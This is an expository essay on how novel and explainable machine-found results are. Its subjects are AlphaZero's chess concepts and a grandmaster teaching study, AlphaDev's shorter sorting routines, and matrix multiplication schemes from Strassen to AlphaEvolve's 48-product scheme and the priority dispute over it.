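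Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version valued material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version valued the pieces soundly but underestimated king attacks and long-term sacrifices by the 64,000-step version. The 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

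Kramnik could explain each improvement in ordinary chess terms, and the improvements came in roughly the order that the concept analysis had found. But his comparison stops at 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the way through training.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those in human games became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share or probability of each move. An untrained AlphaZero treats White's 20 legal first moves as equally likely, which gives 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits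 in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

Over time, people came to play a wider range of openings, whereas AlphaZero's range narrowed as it trained. This doesn't necessarily mean they understood chess very differently, because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, AlphaZero came to put about 80% of its probability on four replies to the king's pawn opening, all standard among human players.

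AlphaZero's opening preferences varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black's main choices on the third move are a pawn to a6 or a knight to f6, known as the Berlin Defence. Players thought the Berlin slightly inferior for many years, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Two of AlphaZero's four runs gave the Berlin a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Someone who knew the training method exactly could not have said which move a new run would favour, but grandmasters already considered both moves about equally good, so neither choice was a new idea.

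### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether one could go beyond human knowledge in the network and learn something new. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, whose team shared five members with McGrath's, tried to do so without starting from human definitions. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, or direction, in the space of the network's activations.

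They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two of its versions, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger of two such players should score about 61% against the other, so these were positions where AlphaZero was still learning late in its training. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rated lower. They looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfies

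v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activations at the same point in an inferior line. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so a working search has to exclude it. The result is a direction that is more strongly present in the chosen plan than in the rejected ones. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

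The search produced many vectors, some of which stood for familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another program could learn them. For each vector, they collected positions that fitted it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to copy the final version's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

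The remaining concepts also had to be novel. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and compared how accurately they could reconstruct each concept vector from each set of activations. They kept a vector only if the activations from AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction regardless of the number of components used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original concepts.

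Researchers counted the independent directions in each set of activations, called the rank, as evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something human games lacked. At layer 19, near the end of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The raw boards had almost identical ranks, 728 and 730, so the gap did not come from more varied input.

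Schut and colleagues use rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is loose because any position whose activations are not a linear combination of the others raises the rank, whether or not it involves a new idea. The novelty test is also indirect. It compares vectors found in AlphaZero's games with AlphaZero's representations of human games, and nobody searched chess literature for the ideas. Passing the test therefore suggests that an idea is rare in grandmaster play, but does not show that no person had thought of it.

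### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title at the time, agreed to be students. Each first looked for the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

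| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The published paper prints 7 of 15 for the fourth player, but the six-point gain it reports would fit 7 of 16, or 44%. It also puts the number of puzzles each grandmaster saw at 36 to 48. That seems to count the first set twice, because the players saw those puzzles again with the answers. If so, each player saw roughly 24 to 32 different positions.

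Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If the lessons had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because their own counts imply at least 0.32 if it is the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts. The gain might still be significant, but by a much smaller margin.

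The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves, rather than because they had understood these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers did something very similar with the program students. It is a pity they did not do it with people, although world champions who can spare several days must be hard to recruit. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

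### The bishop that goes to the wrong square first

One of the first-test puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre, while AlphaZero put it on g5. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway. At first sight, White has only given Black a free pawn move.

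AlphaZero played for the pawn on h6. In its main line, Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black's knight then moves to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six.

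Players usually sacrifice a queen expecting checkmate or a quick return of material, but here White continues developing. White has the better position because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

Chess players already knew about provoking a pawn weakness and about queen sacrifices. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and say the novelty is in the combination, which goes against the usual advice about material. By the definitions used here, the plan is a refinement, though a very improbable one. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of its own king. A grandmaster understood the purpose but still called the pawn break "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

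The individual plans are easier to explain than the concept that supposedly connects them. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's piece placement, and they found links between the vector and the familiar concepts of space and recapture. They also point out that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, because words refer to existing ideas. So a vector may stand for a category that players lack, but nobody has yet said what it is.

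Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests a simpler reason why grandmasters miss such moves: they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The bishop move makes sense only to someone who has seen the queen sacrifice four moves later and judged the resulting position correctly. A player who knows every relevant idea could still fail to calculate that far.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) concludes that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people lack but could learn. Both claims need qualifying. World-class players at first missed three quarters of the puzzles, so AlphaZero clearly made good choices that they usually did not find. But they solved the other quarter without teaching, and their misses could reflect errors in calculation as much as missing concepts.

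The grandmasters' scores and comments suggest that they understood many of the plans once they saw them. However, the researchers had already discarded every concept that failed their test of teachability. Many of the discarded concepts were probably useless or already familiar, but if AlphaZero also had knowledge too complicated to teach through a few examples, the test would have tended to remove that too.

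### What top players adopted

Leading players had begun to learn from AlphaZero years before this experiment. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called it an inspiration for his transformation as a player, according to The Decoder's *alphazero learns human concepts*. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment. They claim causal evidence that at least Carlsen, the highest-rated classical player in history, adopted its new ideas.

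Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the post, was not convinced that this amounted to much. The main new ideas he had seen were that pushing the h-pawn is often better than people thought, that a pawn on h6 can be a stronger weapon than they thought, and that a queen sometimes belongs in the corner. He also listed the return of openings popular in the early twentieth century, such as the Queen's Gambit. He noted that plenty of weaker players had liked the first three ideas all along, "though perhaps not for the right reasons". He doubted that AlphaZero explained much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019, and thought that finding more good players through the internet had raised the standard of play far more.

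Cowen's estimates are impressions, and the abstract alone does not explain how AlphaZero's influence was separated from everything else that changed. Timing provides some evidence that neural engines more broadly influenced play. ChessBase reports that one approach against the Grünfeld became much more popular from 2019, as top players began to use such engines widely. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but players could run Lc0 at home and analyze any position with it, much as Go professionals did with Leela Zero.

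In at least one opening, the neural engines' evaluations matched human judgement better than the older engines' did. The grandmaster Alexander Grischuk noted that older engines gave conflicting evaluations of a line in which White sacrifices a pawn for the initiative. He thought White's chances were clearly good, both practically and objectively. According to ChessBase, the older engines had rated Black's position favourably, while human players and the neural engines both rated it highly dubious.

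## How new machine-found sorting and matrix multiplication algorithms were

It is easier to check whether a machine-found algorithm is new than whether a chess concept is. Schut and colleagues had to use an indirect calculation to judge the novelty of AlphaZero's chess concepts, because nobody can look up an idea that has no name. A claim about an algorithm usually comes with a number, such as how many instructions it needs to sort three values, which anyone can compare with dated papers and public code. DeepMind announced three well-known sets of machine-found algorithms between 2022 and 2025, and other researchers began checking how novel they were almost at once.

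### AlphaDev's missing instruction

Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into shorter ones, then sorting those with fixed routines for three, four or five values. These small routines run so often that removing even one instruction is worthwhile. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues treated the search for better routines as a single-player game. Their program, AlphaDev, writes assembly code, in which each line is one processor instruction. Each move adds an instruction, and AlphaDev earns rewards for code that sorts its test lists correctly and is short or fast.

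The usual human solution for three values A, B and C is a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that each swap two values if they are in the wrong order:

1. Compare B with C and swap them if necessary, so that B ≤ C.
2. Compare A with C. The larger value is the largest of all three and goes last. The smaller, min(A, C), goes first for now.
3. Compare that value with B. The smaller of the two goes first and the larger goes in the middle.

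The first output is therefore min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's code computes min(A, B) instead, which gives the same result because step 1 has already ensured that C is no smaller than B. For example, step 1 turns the list 9, 5, 2 into 9, 2, 5, so the smallest value is min(9, 2). The code still needs min(A, C) to find the middle value, but it no longer has to copy that value into the place reserved for the first output, which saves one instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues named this trick the AlphaDev swap move.

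AlphaDev shortened the three-value routine from 18 instructions to 17 and the five-value routine from 46 to 42. Its four-value routine had 28 instructions, the same number as the human one. DeepMind contributed the new routines to the C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, and reported speed gains of up to 70% for lists of five values and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

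Shorter code alone can hardly explain the 70%, since four instructions are less than 9% of 46. Much of the gain probably came from an older idea, removing branches, which are points where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next. The library's previous routines contained branches, and the new ones don't. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, had already built branch-free code from sorting networks and used it for the short lists in Quicksort, a standard sorting method. They expected no real advantage based on the number of comparisons and swaps, but they measured significant speed-ups, because modern processors can execute several such instructions at once.

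Within two months of AlphaDev's publication, Cassio Neri had posted a note on his own variants of the three-value routine, titled *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, reported that the chatbot GPT-4 found the same removable instruction when he asked it to improve the original code, though this evidence is weakened by the fact that he already knew an instruction could be removed. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later produced small sorting routines by enumerating programs. This approach needs no training, and if it covers every program up to a given length, it can prove that no shorter one exists.

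All of these replies came after AlphaDev, so they don't show that anyone already knew the swap move, but they suggest that it was easy to find once someone looked. The move is also a refinement, since it keeps the sorting network and drops a step that one inequality makes unnecessary.

### Strassen's seven products

Matrix multiplication has a longer and more disputed record than these small sorting routines. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry in the product of two matrices, one multiplies each number in a row of the first by the matching number in a column of the second and adds the results. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, the top right entry is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which takes two multiplications. The product has four entries, so the textbook method takes eight multiplications.

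In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out his method:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The four entries are then c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅, c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ and c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. The unwanted terms cancel. In c₁₂, for instance, the −a₁₁b₂₂ in p₃ cancels the +a₁₁b₂₂ in p₅, which leaves the two terms of the textbook formula.

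This version needs 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method needs four, so it isn't worth using for single numbers. It is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices, which take much more work to multiply than to add. Two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied by splitting each into four 2×2 blocks, applying the seven-product method to the blocks, and applying it again within each block product. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. With repeated splitting, multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^2.807 multiplications, because log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807. The recursion works only because every product keeps the a's on the left and the b's on the right. Unlike with numbers, changing the order of matrices generally changes their product.

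A scheme like Strassen's can look different without being different. For any invertible matrices X, Y and Z of the right size,

(XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹) = X(AB)Z⁻¹.

Applying a scheme to the altered matrices on the left and then undoing the alteration therefore gives another scheme with the same number of multiplications, which mathematicians treat as equivalent to the first. Every seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices is equivalent to Strassen's, by a theorem recalled in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025). A program searching for such schemes could therefore find only Strassen's method or an equivalent version of it.

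Larger matrices leave more room for improvement. Since a 1970 report by Richard Brent, researchers have been able to write the search for a multiplication scheme as a system of equations. In a 4×4 scheme, each product has 16 coefficients for the entries of A, 16 for the entries of B, and 16 that determine which outputs it goes into. A scheme with 48 products therefore has 2,304 unknowns. They must satisfy 4⁶ = 4,096 equations, which require every wanted term to appear once in the right place and everything else to cancel. A scheme that satisfies these equations exactly works for all 4×4 matrices, which passing a simulation or a set of test cases would not guarantee. Disputes are therefore about who found a scheme first and how much it matters.

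### AlphaTensor and the random walks that beat it

DeepMind's AlphaTensor adapted AlphaZero to this problem (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*). The program plays a single-player game on a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products of matrix entries belong in which output entry. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication. The game ends when only zeros remain, so the number of moves equals the number of multiplications in the resulting algorithm.

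For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47, but only over the field with two elements, a number system containing just 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Terms that appear twice cancel in this system, so some schemes work only there. In the same system, AlphaTensor reduced the count for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96. A few days after the paper appeared, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced a scheme with 95.

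Their method involved no neural network at all. It relies on the flip, a small rearrangement that Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, define exactly. Suppose that a scheme contains the products x·y and x·y′, which share the factor x, and adds the first to one set of outputs and the second to another. One can replace the second product with x·(y′ − y) and add x·y to both sets of outputs. The outputs that used to receive x·y′ now receive x·y + x·(y′ − y), which is the same thing. As an identity between tensors, this is

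A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗B⊗(C + C′) + A⊗(B′ − B)⊗C′,

where A and B hold the coefficients of a product's two factors and C those of its outputs.

A flip usually leaves the number of products unchanged. Occasionally it turns a factor into zero, which removes that product, or it leaves two products that match in two of their three parts and can be merged. Every flip keeps the scheme correct, so a computer can start from any correct scheme, such as the textbook one, and flip at random until the number of products drops. Researchers call the network of all these schemes a flip graph.

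The random walk has no way to distinguish promising schemes from unpromising ones with the same number of multiplications, yet it found a scheme for 5×5 matrices that uses fewer multiplications than AlphaTensor's. This clearly illustrates Arbital's point that a machine can surprise people without superior skill, since people are bad at making billions of flips without an error.

Some later versions added a reverse step, which splits one product into two so that the walk can escape a dead end. Others restricted the walk to symmetrical schemes, which cut the number of products for 5×5 matrices to 93. Medley and colleagues run over a billion steps a second on a single graphics processor, and found a way to multiply 7×7 matrices over the two-element field with 245 products, three fewer than the previous record. Neither result improves on Strassen's algorithm for very large matrices, because applying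 them recursively gives exponents of log₅ 93 ≈ 2.816 and log₇ 245 ≈ 2.827, both above Strassen's 2.807.

New matrix multiplication schemes are plentiful. In 1976, Julian Laderman found a scheme that multiplies 3×3 matrices using 23 products. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large dataset of schemes with the same count, more than half of which came from a numerical method and the rest from flips. Each new scheme must differ from a pool of known ones. Announcements in this field concentrate on the number of products, the usual measure, because a new scheme can be no better by that measure than Laderman's.

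### AlphaEvolve's 48 products

In May 2025 DeepMind announced a 4×4 scheme with 48 products for matrices of complex numbers, which have the form x + yi with i² = −1. It came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an evaluator keeps the better versions. DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimiser, a program that starts with random coefficients and adjusts them step by step to reduce how badly they violate Brent's equations. AlphaEvolve rewrote parts of this optimiser, including how it chooses starting values and how it pushes coefficients towards round numbers. The improved optimiser then found the scheme. The machine-made optimiser and scheme were new, but the formulation of the problem was 55 years old.

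*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports results for all 54 matrix sizes tested. AlphaEvolve matched the best known count for 38, improved it for 14, and fell short for two.

Going from 49 to 48 multiplications lowers the exponent of the recursive method from log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 to log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792. Matrices with 1,024 rows need five rounds of the 4×4 scheme, so the number of multiplications falls by just under 10%, from 49⁵ = 282,475,249 to 48⁵ = 254,803,968.

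Exponents lower than 2.792 were already known. Theorists had proved that exponents as low as 2.371339 are possible, according to Moran and colleagues, although those methods are faster only for astronomically large matrices. Small schemes had also achieved lower exponents, such as one by A. V. Smirnov that multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 products. Combining it with its two rotated versions gives a scheme for 54×54 matrices with 40³ = 64,000 products, and log₅₄ 64,000 is about 2.774. AlphaEvolve's record is for 4×4 matrices, which matter mostly because they are the smallest size at which one could hope to beat Strassen's method by applying it twice and then finding a saving.

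### The claim of 56 years

DeepMind described the result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. Readers soon pointed to a method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, a year before Strassen's. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The right side has three multiplications and the left only two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so one can calculate them once and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries of a 4×4 product then takes two multiplications, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two more each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

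Winograd's identity fails for blocks, however, because expanding it gives y₂x₂, which has to equal x₂y₂, and matrices generally don't commute. His method therefore works for a single 4×4 product of ordinary numbers but not recursively, and it doesn't improve on the textbook exponent. Abraham Waksman reduced the 4×4 count for entries that commute to 46 in 1970. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) lowers the count for some odd sizes, and *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) also studies this separate problem. AlphaTensor's 47 is not a counterexample either, since it holds only where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind's words "in this setting" cover both cases.

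They don't cover the work of Igor Kaporin, a mathematician at the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. The abstract of Kaporin (2024), *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, reports a 4×4 scheme with 48 products. The journal received the paper on 13 March 2024, about fourteen months before DeepMind's announcement. The paper also reports 32 products for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix, another size that AlphaEvolve's developers listed as an improvement.

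In a second paper, *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, Kaporin explains that he used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to cut the number of unknowns several-fold. He then had a computer solve the remaining equations numerically by least squares, adjusting the unknowns to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. He cites a separate check that the resulting scheme, which has complex coefficients, is correct to within the rounding error of computer arithmetic. This falls short of an exact proof, but Moran and colleagues credit him with a complex 48-product algorithm, and Dumas and colleagues mention a similar earlier result in a footnote.

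AlphaEvolve's scheme was new in 2025, although Kaporin's had already reached 48 multiplications. Moran and colleagues prove that no scheme with real coefficients is equivalent to Kaporin's, while Dumas and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve's is equivalent to one whose coefficients are ordinary fractions. The two schemes therefore can't be equivalent to each other, and AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful.

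Programs found the coefficients of both Kaporin's scheme and AlphaEvolve's, so the dispute concerns two machine-designed artifacts. Kaporin chose the symmetries and wrote the solver himself, whereas AlphaEvolve did a large part of the corresponding work on its optimiser. The correction has spread slowly, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* still called AlphaEvolve's the first 48-product algorithm in April 2026. It also says that the algorithm works over the real numbers, which is true of the later equivalent but not of the complex scheme AlphaEvolve produced.

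### From complex coefficients to usable code

Dumas and colleagues published that equivalent in June 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement. They used the scheme's symmetries to find matrices X, Y and Z that remove i from every coefficient. The resulting coefficients include halves, so the scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. This was human work built on a machine's result, not an independent discovery of a 48-product scheme. Moran and colleagues later developed a systematic procedure for searching for such matrices, and proved that no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's scheme has only whole-number coefficients.

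A low number of multiplications does not make a scheme fast, because the additions also take time. The first fractional version needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants for each 4×4 step. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced this to 204 in October 2026. The best version of Strassen's method that they cite for 4×4 matrices uses 49 products and 156 other operations. These counts give the following totals for two matrices with 1,024 rows, if one applies each scheme all the way down to single numbers:

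| Method | Products of entries | All operations |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1,073,741,824 | 2,146,435,072 |
| Strassen's, 49 products per step | 282,475,249 | 1,612,855,885 |
| 48 products, 2025 version | 254,803,968 | 2,752,708,608 |
| 48 products, October 2026 version | 254,803,968 | 1,872,494,592 |

At this size, the first fractional version needs more operations than the textbook method. The newest one needs fewer than the textbook method but 16% more than Strassen's. These totals somewhat understate its practical value, because practical programs stop the recursion at fairly large blocks, where multiplications account for most of the work. But a program that uses the scheme only once saves at most one block product in 49, or about 2%. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues also give variants that first convert the matrices into another form and need fewer operations afterwards, though the conversion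 itself adds work.

The scheme may have a more practical advantage in accuracy. Computers round their results, and fast methods tend to accumulate larger errors than the textbook method. In a version of the scheme from Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, the error bound grows roughly as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their first version and n^2.772 for Strassen's method. This ranking holds when the size of the inputs is measured by the square root of the sum of their squared entries. When it is measured by the largest entry, Strassen's method has the best bound, with an exponent of 3.585 against 3.605. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods compared.

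Researchers have used AlphaEvolve's other schemes in the same way. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports random walks that started from several of them and moved between matrix sizes. Such walks reduced the number of products used to multiply a 2×6 matrix by a 6×7 matrix from 67 to 66. A person, a language model and a random number generator each contributed a stage, so it is hard to say which of them designed the result.

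As of October 2026, the best known methods for multiplying two 4×4 matrices used 48 multiplications in any number system that allows division by 2, and 47 in those where 1 + 1 = 0.

### The claimed limit of 9/4

In November 2026, OpenAI made a much larger claim about ω, the lowest exponent that any method can approach as matrices grow. The output has n² entries, so ω cannot be below 2, and many theorists suspected that it was exactly 2. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI published an argument in October that methods can get arbitrarily close to 2.25, followed on 24 November by a preprint arguing that none can do better. OpenAI credits both to an unnamed internal model.

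The November argument works by contradiction. If matrix multiplication allowed an exponent below 9/4, one could compress the calculations that check many separate lists for repeated values to below a known minimum size for that task. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the resulting bound as at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for any exact method of multiplying n×n matrices. For 4×4 matrices the bound is only 12, so the result would not rule out schemes with far fewer than 48 products.

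If the October result holds, the algorithm is clearly novel, because it lowers the best known exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25 in one step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by the November half, because of the prospect of proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent.

Neither half is settled yet. OpenAI released a version of the November proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but that version covers only methods without division. No independent review had appeared when the preprint came out, and Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* notes that OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October because of a sign error. Press reports also disagree on what the October manuscript proved, since NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives its bound as 2.371177. The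 mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

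## Whether people can read and explain what AlphaEvolve and later systems find

Algebra confirms that AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme for matrix multiplication is correct, but it doesn't explain why 48 products are enough. Such a design is opaque if experts can't explain it even after seeing it. AlphaEvolve is a good system to test because everything it writes is code that people can read.

### How AlphaEvolve works

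Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the program that may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any advice or papers the user has provided.
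3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of old code and its replacement. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code, often with comments, that a programmer can follow line by line. But in mathematics, the answer is often an object that the program finds rather than the program itself. The researchers mostly had AlphaEvolve write search routines, each with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. The final object often came from a series of routines, some good at making large early gains and others at fine-tuning. Reading these routines shows how AlphaEvolve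 searched, but not necessarily why the final object is good.

### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

The clearest case of readable output comes from Google's data centres, where a system called Borg assigns each job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are free, those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing rule for ranking machines and tried out changes in a simulator that replayed past workloads. It arrived at

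score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the same for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room. The two ratios add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalise lopsided fits. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 40 processors and 10 GB free has more room overall but scores about −9, because the job would leave 36 processors free with only 2 GB of memory.

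According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had been in use for over a year. The engineers chose the rule over a deep reinforcement learning approach, which would typically have used a neural network to do the ranking. The formula performed better, and they found it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

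Although these are Google's own measurements, anyone can confirm that the formula is simple. A reader can see which machines it would select, but only tests on Google's workloads could show that these four terms, equally weighted, are a good choice. The code also misleadingly calls c and m "residuals", when they measure what the job would take, not what would remain.

Another engineering result was even easier to understand. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that conventional design software independently caught the same redundancy at a later stage of the design.

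### Constructions that are easy to check and hard to explain

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the constructions it matched were probably already optimal. Most of the improvements were on open problems suggested by outside mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

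One of the improvements concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The best proven upper limit is 868, so there may be room for many more. A computer can easily check a list of 593 positions, but the list doesn't explain why the extra ball fits or show whether another would.

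Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give a more extreme example. Convolving a function with itself means sliding a mirror image of its graph across the original and recording how much they overlap at each position. The problem is to find a function f, never negative, for which the result h is as close as possible to a flat-topped block. The score is

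∫h² / (max h × ∫h).

If h were a perfect block, it would score 1. If f is a block, h is a triangle and scores 2/3. The record was 0.8892, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. After two other researchers reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also began using these methods and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. The function is so irregular that it is difficult to plot. Anyone can recompute its score, but the list of 50,000 heights doesn't show why the function scores so well.

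### When people could turn the output into a proof

Georgiev and colleagues, who include Tao, tried 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction for most of them, improved several, and failed to match the literature on others. When the researchers wanted a result they could understand, they asked for a program that worked at every size and scored it on many sizes at once. A list of numbers can't work at every size, so AlphaEvolve had to find a general pattern.

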